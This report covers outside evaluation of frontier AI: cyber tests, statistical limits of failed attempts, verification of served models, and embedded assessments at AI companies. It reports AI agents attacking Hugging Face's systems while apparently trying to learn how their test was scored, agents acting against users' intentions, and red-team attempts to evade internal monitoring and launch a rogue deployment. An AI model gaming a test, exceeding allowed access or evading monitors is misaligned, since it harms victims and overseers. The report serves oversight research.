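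Capability is harder to measure without full access. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The institutes did not specify how they accessed the model, but they reported that its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

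One was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed every step in one of its ten attempts.

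### What successes and failures prove

That one completed attack established that Kimi K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network when someone directs it and gives it initial access. A single success is enough to establish a capability under the tested conditions, once an evaluator has ruled out cheating and leaked answers, so the nine other attempts indicate only that the model is unreliable. Its 41 failures to achieve code execution do not establish that it cannot do so, because another prompt, a better scaffold or one more attempt might have worked.

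Failures can still limit how likely success is. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
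| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 attempts, 3 divided by n is a good approximation.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten attempts failed, in which case the institutes would have reported that the model could not finish the attack.

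The bound applies only to the prompt, tools, budget and task that the evaluator used. Applying the formula to the 41 exploit tasks would not show that Kimi K3 succeeds on at most 7% of vulnerabilities, because the tasks were different problems in one piece of software and an attacker may pick an easier target. Even a valid bound may not be reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly, since a model with a 3% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

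More attempts cost more money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one full run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A hundred runs would cost roughly $4,600 and $8,500 respectively, which a small nonprofit could afford for one task but not for hundreds of tasks. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running trials where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

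### Safe harbour for good-faith testers

Someone who sends a closed model thousands of hostile prompts looks much like an attacker, and a developer's terms of service may forbid such testing. The company could close the tester's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. The legal promise is of limited use without this protection, because a suspended account can end a project.

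Longpre and colleagues based their proposal on computer security, where many companies already promised to protect people who reported ordinary software flaws. They wanted similar protection for research on how models behave.

Two years later, outside testers still had no general protection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed safe harbours among the next steps for policymakers and developers. They favoured a targeted version that would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. They also wanted to avoid a "liability gap", presumably meaning that nobody would be responsible for harm a careless tester causes. OpenAI's more permissive terms for noncommercial research on public models cover publication rather than protection against suspension. Researchers who run open-weight models on their own machines have no account to lose, which is another reason so much independent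 work concerns those models.

### Checking published claims

A developer usually publishes benchmark scores with a new model, and an outsider can check whether the model does as well on other tests. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) did this for a Chinese open-weight model. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, then about eight months old.

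CAISI reached its estimate with item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 more points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving any given task.

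DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 had similar scores on some well-known public benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 91%, respectively. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model, or public test questions may have been in the training data. CAISI's results are compatible with either explanation.

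CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so readers have reason to ask whether it chose tests that favoured American models. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, which partly addresses this concern. Outsiders can repeat the public tests on the downloaded weights, but not PortBench, which is kept secret so that it stays out of training data.

Comparing two developers' claims without running any tests is less reliable. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Even CAISI gave GLM-5.2 scores of both 21% and 24% on ExploitBench in two reports from the same month. A lead of a few points in a company's launch announcement is therefore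 weak evidence that its model is better.

Published documents are more useful for finding omissions. For example, Z.ai compared GLM-5.2's coding skills with those of Claude but published no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, sets out the components that companies' commitments share, so readers can also notice when a company's commitments lack one. But comparing policies doesn't show whether a company follows its own, and readers of published results usually can't tell whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable ones.

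### Reconstructing incidents from outside

When an AI agent attacks someone else's computers, the victim has evidence that the developer does not control. Hugging Face's forensic analysis of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models identified roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. A victim's records can establish what an intruder did and when, even before anyone knows the intruder was an AI.

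They rarely explain why the model did it. METR addressed this problem in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a proposal published on 28 July. As The Decoder describes it, investigators would determine which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also examine whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

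Investigators would need the developer's help to answer most of these questions. METR wants them to be able to run every model involved, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Retraining a model without certain data would also be useful, to check whether the behaviour disappears. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first, so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

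Public traces also give a biased picture of how often such incidents happen, because many never become public. METR's May 2026 risk report, which drew on extensive non-public information from four developers, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### What public testing cannot reach

One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research prototype, which no public tester could have examined. Companies may use such models internally for months, with permissions that no customer has. Public testers can start only after a model's release, but METR had argued in January 2025 that even testing just before release is an inadequate way to manage the risk, because models can be dangerous before public deployment.

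A company can also change a model after outsiders have tested it. It might adjust the filters or send some requests to a cheaper model, and users could not reliably tell. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change.

An outsider can rerun the same test every week, but chance variation hides small changes. With 100 attempts each time, a success rate near 50% has to move by about 14 percentage points for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a drop from 50% to 40% would probably go unnoticed.

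### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

Cryptography offers a more direct check. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of the weights that does not reveal them, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof, which fails if the text did not come from the committed model. An evaluator could collect proofs during a test and again after release. If both sets match the same fingerprint, the public is getting the weights that the evaluator tested.

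Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements, which are Anthropic's own. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the system proved about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds. But generating the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

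FlashProve's reported speed is much higher than that of earlier systems. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that such proofs took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At its reported speed, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

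A provider might not have to prove which model produced every reply. If checkers picked one reply in a thousand at random, after the provider had sent it, this would add about 7–9% to the computing required. By the same formula used for failed attempts, if 1% of replies came from a substitute model, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

FlashProve is not ready for that. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while a single run on AISI's simulated network may use 100 million. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. The version of the model it covers calculates in whole numbers and picks words without randomness, so its replies might not match those of the model as normally served. Anthropic does not guarantee that its paper, formal protocol and running code agree, and it warns that the time a proof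 takes might leak information about the weights. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory has plans to deploy it.

Some methods require less computation but prove less. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compress some of a model's activations into a short code that the provider sends with its reply. A checker runs the same model, computes the code again and compares the two, which exposes a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. The checker needs the weights for this, so the method suits open-weight models better than closed ones. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running.

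These proofs connect an evaluation to the model that people use. They do not establish that the model is safe or show which other models the company is running, and they would presumably not detect a change in the filters around the model.

### Secure computing environments

Evaluators can use secure hardware to answer a wider range of questions with much less computation. A trusted execution environment is a secure enclave built into a processor. When the enclave starts, the chip measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurement with a key built into the hardware, a process called attestation. A remote checker compares the signed measurement with the expected one to learn whether the approved program is running.

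A secure computing environment could protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation. The developer would load its weights into the environment, and the evaluator would load its private test questions. Both would inspect the test program beforehand, and only the agreed results would come out. The evaluator would learn the scores without seeing the weights, and the developer could not train its next model on the questions. The same environment could run a fixed search over confidential logs or training data and release only the number of matches.

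The hardware is already on sale, so this approach is closer to practical use than full cryptographic proofs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* examines how the approach could protect model weights and user data. NIST has announced that CAISI signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for analysing data without handing it over.

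The weakness is that checkers must trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical control of the machine. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that sophisticated physical attacks fall outside the protection such hardware claims to offer. This may be acceptable when a developer and an evaluator broadly trust each other and mainly want to prevent leaks, but it is a serious problem when the checker suspects the developer of cheating, because the developer usually has the machine in its own data centre. The developer can also refuse to use the system, as it can with cryptographic proofs.

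## What have evaluators learned from inside the companies?

Outsiders cannot measure how well a developer supervises its own AI agents, or how fast its unreleased models are improving, unless the company gives them access. Between March and November 2026, evaluators reported on five engagements that gave them some of this access. METR took part in all five, and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined two.

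| Subject | Evaluators and time | Access | Main result | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents (March) | One METR researcher, three weeks | Part of the monitoring system, on site | Several new weaknesses | A report, with sensitive details open to redaction |
| Agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (May) | METR, covering one month | Internal models, chains of thought, non-public information | Agents plausibly able and motivated to start a small rogue deployment | A report; the companies approved any non-public evidence in it |
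| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (21 July to 11 August) | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Several new weaknesses; fixes unverified | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| The attack on Hugging Face (August) | METR and Redwood, six days on site | Transcripts and answers from staff, but no use of the model involved | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack | A report |
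| Research speed at Anthropic (12 August to 29 October) | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast as before | The conclusions, without most of the key evidence |

### The first pilot and the Frontier Risk Report

METR's first engagement tested whether Anthropic would notice if one of its agents misbehaved. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, and AI companies now give agents much of their coding and research work. A monitoring system watches the agents and flags harmful behaviour, and one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the researcher was assigned to imagine being an evil version of Claude and find a way to launch a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running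 without human knowledge.

A researcher who spent three weeks examining part of a system at Anthropic found several weaknesses that nobody had identified before. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It reports that METR considered one weakness "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. But three weeks of one person's work on part of the system cannot establish that the rest of it works.

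METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR tested the most capable internal models at each company, read their chains of thought and received non-public information about how the companies used them. It grouped its findings under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance).

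The main conclusion, from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. This is a weaker finding than evidence that any agent did so. The 44 documented cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions are presumably evidence about motive more than ability.

backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's announcements, describes how publication worked. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that would appear in the public version. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information from the participants was important to its conclusions. This tells readers much more than a bare acknowledgement of redactions would.

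However, a company could leave the exercise without readers being told. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. METR's assurance about redactions doesn't address this, because it covers only the companies that stayed.

### Two engagements at OpenAI

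METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in a similar way between 21 July and 11 August. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered and find out whether agents could, in principle, disable or get around it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher. The two had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices, which never left the building. They could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff.

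They too found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October. The review also covered the system only as it existed up to 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. The findings are therefore good evidence about the system in July, but the evidence about its current state comes from OpenAI. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* describes the exercise as a pilot for giving outsiders deep access. It was more conclusive as a pilot, because two outsiders worked inside a frontier company for three weeks under tight security and still found problems.

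The public learned less from this exercise than from the *Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether something important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

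Their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was shorter, at six days on site. Hugging Face's records already showed much of what the intruding agents did, but not why. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that about 700 of roughly 1,200 had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

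Charnock and colleagues report that being on site helped the investigators ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were reading and request a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps. But they could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. Without the model, they could not test their explanation by recreating the situation, a test that METR's July proposal for such investigations had recommended. The small team also had too much material to read in six days, so it delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR's account of the motive is the best available from outside the company, but it is an interpretation of transcripts, and nobody has yet confirmed it by experiment.

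### Has AI sped up Anthropic's research?

METR's longest engagement concerned the pace of research at Anthropic. If AI does a growing share of AI development, new models could arrive at shorter intervals, leaving less time to check that each one is safe. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems would develop their own successors without human help.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for this risk. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automation of research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project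 or see the unredacted report. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had produced a considerable speed-up, but by less than a factor of two, the company's own threshold. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that Anthropic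 was so close to its threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow it down. The team received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written and forecasts for future models. It also interviewed about 15 people, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made it possible to finish the work in 11 weeks, but it also meant METR depended on the company's staff to find and explain much of the evidence.

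Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

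### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

The main public evidence on the pace of Anthropic's progress is a benchmark index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

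This confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the choice of method. The estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

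Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated a higher acceleration than the 1.7 given in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from released models alone could have been explained as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make this explanation much harder to defend, and no outsider could have plotted them without Anthropic's permission.

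METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers saw "signs of life".

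The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because a company does not move 12 times faster when each person completes individual tasks 12 times faster.

Cotra argues that a large gain of this kind is nevertheless what one should expect if overall progress has doubled. In her model, progress has two sources: growth in training compute, and better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Call their normal contributions c and a. If c stays the same and total progress doubles, the contribution of algorithms has to grow by a factor of

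(2(a + c) − c) / a = 2 + c/a

This factor is 2.5 to 3 if compute normally contributes 50% to 100% as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same compute, doubling the rate would therefore take 4 times as much labour, and tripling it would take 9 times as much. She raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her result is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the agreement only modestly supports either number, because different assumptions about the importance of experiments would change her result considerably and the self-reports remain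 unreliable.

METR found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its current view. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's assessment supports the more limited claim that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

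Before seeing the internal evidence, METR's researchers would have been surprised by a clear acceleration, because research usually yields diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on compute, which had not grown unusually fast. Afterwards, most of the small team that worked on the project thought that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and headlines reported this doubling. But they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer to 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, a year of work would produce about 16 months of progress at the old pace, and at 3 it would produce three years' worth.

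The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. The baseline growth rate, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually low. On the other hand, some measures have sped up further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how quickly models' real-world effects were growing.

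### What Anthropic removed, and how it responded

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

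The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can examine the benchmark index and its sensitivity to different methods. But as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers can hardly check the 80% figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read the same evidence differently, so its absence matters more than if it had pointed clearly to one answer. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

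Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, responded on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to quantify (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off, but he thought it had made the right call.

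The second reason deserves some weight, since teaching rivals how to accelerate would partly defeat the purpose of a report that warns about acceleration. But both reasons support the same redactions, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the material would have helped a competitor. Anthropic could also have the evidence checked without publishing it, by showing the full report to a second evaluator or a government body under the same confidentiality terms. Thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the report.

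METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR (2026) had also issued an original and an updated review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update.

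McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its policy. The company's position on the threshold changed within days. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had warned investors in early November that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed an amendment on 10 November announcing that it had concluded it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

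Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy counts either observed or expected acceleration. The filing makes METR's conclusion more credible, but it is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic and METR drew on much of the same internal data. It also does not show that METR's report caused the change, since the earlier warning to investors came before the report.

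### A design for regular embedded assessments

Each of these engagements had its own terms. In September, Charnock, who also helped devise the AL1 to AL3 access levels, and colleagues set out how embedded assessments could become a regular practice. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised them employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed general support. These promises left most of the practical details open, which the paper divides into seven questions.

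| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; the alignment of models | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Use of internal systems, interviews and meetings, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work; the company must give reasons for a refusal |
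| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously, with flexible periodic reviews as a stopgap |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | An ongoing presence, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of these in advance |
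| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow redaction right and a statement of whether redactions are material |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government body | An accountable senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if these fail |

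The third area to examine is alignment. Evaluators would test whether a model deceives people or cheats on its tasks at any point from early training to daily use, and judge whether the developer's current methods of preventing this are likely to work on more capable models. After each review, the developer would publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts and report on its progress.

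Charnock and colleagues argue that bringing evaluators on site is more secure. A remote evaluator's credentials travel over the internet, where an attacker may steal them, whereas on site the developer can supply the computers and control what leaves the building. Other industries already bring inspectors on site. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, the inspectors get a lockable office and can read the relevant systems but not change them.

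Developers still have reason to hesitate, because evaluators on site may overhear plans unrelated to their review, and some may later join a rival. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. They note that ordinary employees can sometimes switch companies immediately, so an evaluator bound by a waiting period might pose less risk in this respect than an employee.

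Companies that fear what an honest evaluator will find are harder to reassure. A court might order the evaluator to hand over its records, much as one ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach there. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. But they also suggest exit clauses that might let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses would recreate the weakness of the *Frontier Risk Report* unless the evaluator also had to announce that a company had withdrawn.

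None of the five engagements met the whole standard, and all were temporary. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a far broader right than the one in the paper, but METR could at least disclose that the redactions mattered. The OpenAI monitoring pilot did not allow even that.

Staffing may be an equally serious obstacle. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to study one question at one company. Maintaining that effort continuously at four companies would take ten of its around 35 staff, and reviewing all three recommended areas would presumably take more. The assessments would also compete with testing before release, which is already short of time.

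### Is access evidence?

Soon after the chief executives made their promises, the think tank Brookings published a sceptical reply, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), on how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. The objection in its title is fair, since a company can announce that evaluators have desks in its offices before they have established anything. The five engagements are enough to test that objection at least partly.

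Access gave the evaluators evidence they could not have obtained otherwise. They found weaknesses in both monitoring systems that the companies had not known about, and OpenAI says it acted on those in its system. In the November assessment, METR disagreed with Anthropic's public account of its research speed. Anthropic had said in August that its research had not sped up by a factor of two. METR compared this with the private report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

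The public learned much less. Readers of the OpenAI pilot's summary learn that the monitoring had flaws in July, but they have only OpenAI's word that the flaws are gone. Readers of the November assessment learn what METR believes and roughly how confident it is, but they cannot follow most of the reasoning. The assessment is closer to expert testimony than to a scientific result that others can check, and its value depends on how much readers trust METR. The objection is largely right about what the public can verify, but it would be wrong to conclude that the access produced nothing.

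Some of the remedies are quick. METR and Redwood could return to OpenAI for a few days and retry their attacks, which would test the claimed fixes. The estimate for Anthropic would benefit most from a second team with the same access, because METR's own researchers disagreed about the evidence and hardly anyone else outside the company has read it.

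## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish?

Outside evaluation of unreleased models is a voluntary exchange. The developer grants access, which it can narrow or end, and in return gains credibility that it cannot get by vouching for its own work. OpenAI lists trust in its evaluations and safeguards among the benefits it hopes to gain from outside tests. The evaluator depends more on the developer than the developer does on the evaluator, because a developer can invite a different evaluator, but an evaluator that loses access cannot get the same unreleased model elsewhere.

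Evaluators therefore have a reason not to offend developers, and some admit that it affects their work. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But Reuters reported in October that they also said a wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. In its May report on four companies, METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. A reader commenting on that report pointed to a footnote in which METR describes setting a "relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction. This doesn't make the findings false, but the reports are probably somewhat gentler than they would have been if based on the evidence alone.

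METR's confidentiality policy also restricts its own staff. They may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information, and they should avoid blanket statements about what a company can or cannot do, except in official communications. This protects secrets, but it also prevents the outsiders who know a company best from speaking freely about it.

### September's promises and October's negotiations

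In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give up some control over what evaluators may see and publish. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman announced on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

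More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. At the end of the month, the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text did not specify how to carry it out.

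The promises also left unclear where editorial control ends and confidentiality begins. Editorial control lets a company change a conclusion or stop its publication, while a redaction right only lets it remove facts. But if it removes enough facts, nobody can check the conclusion that remains.

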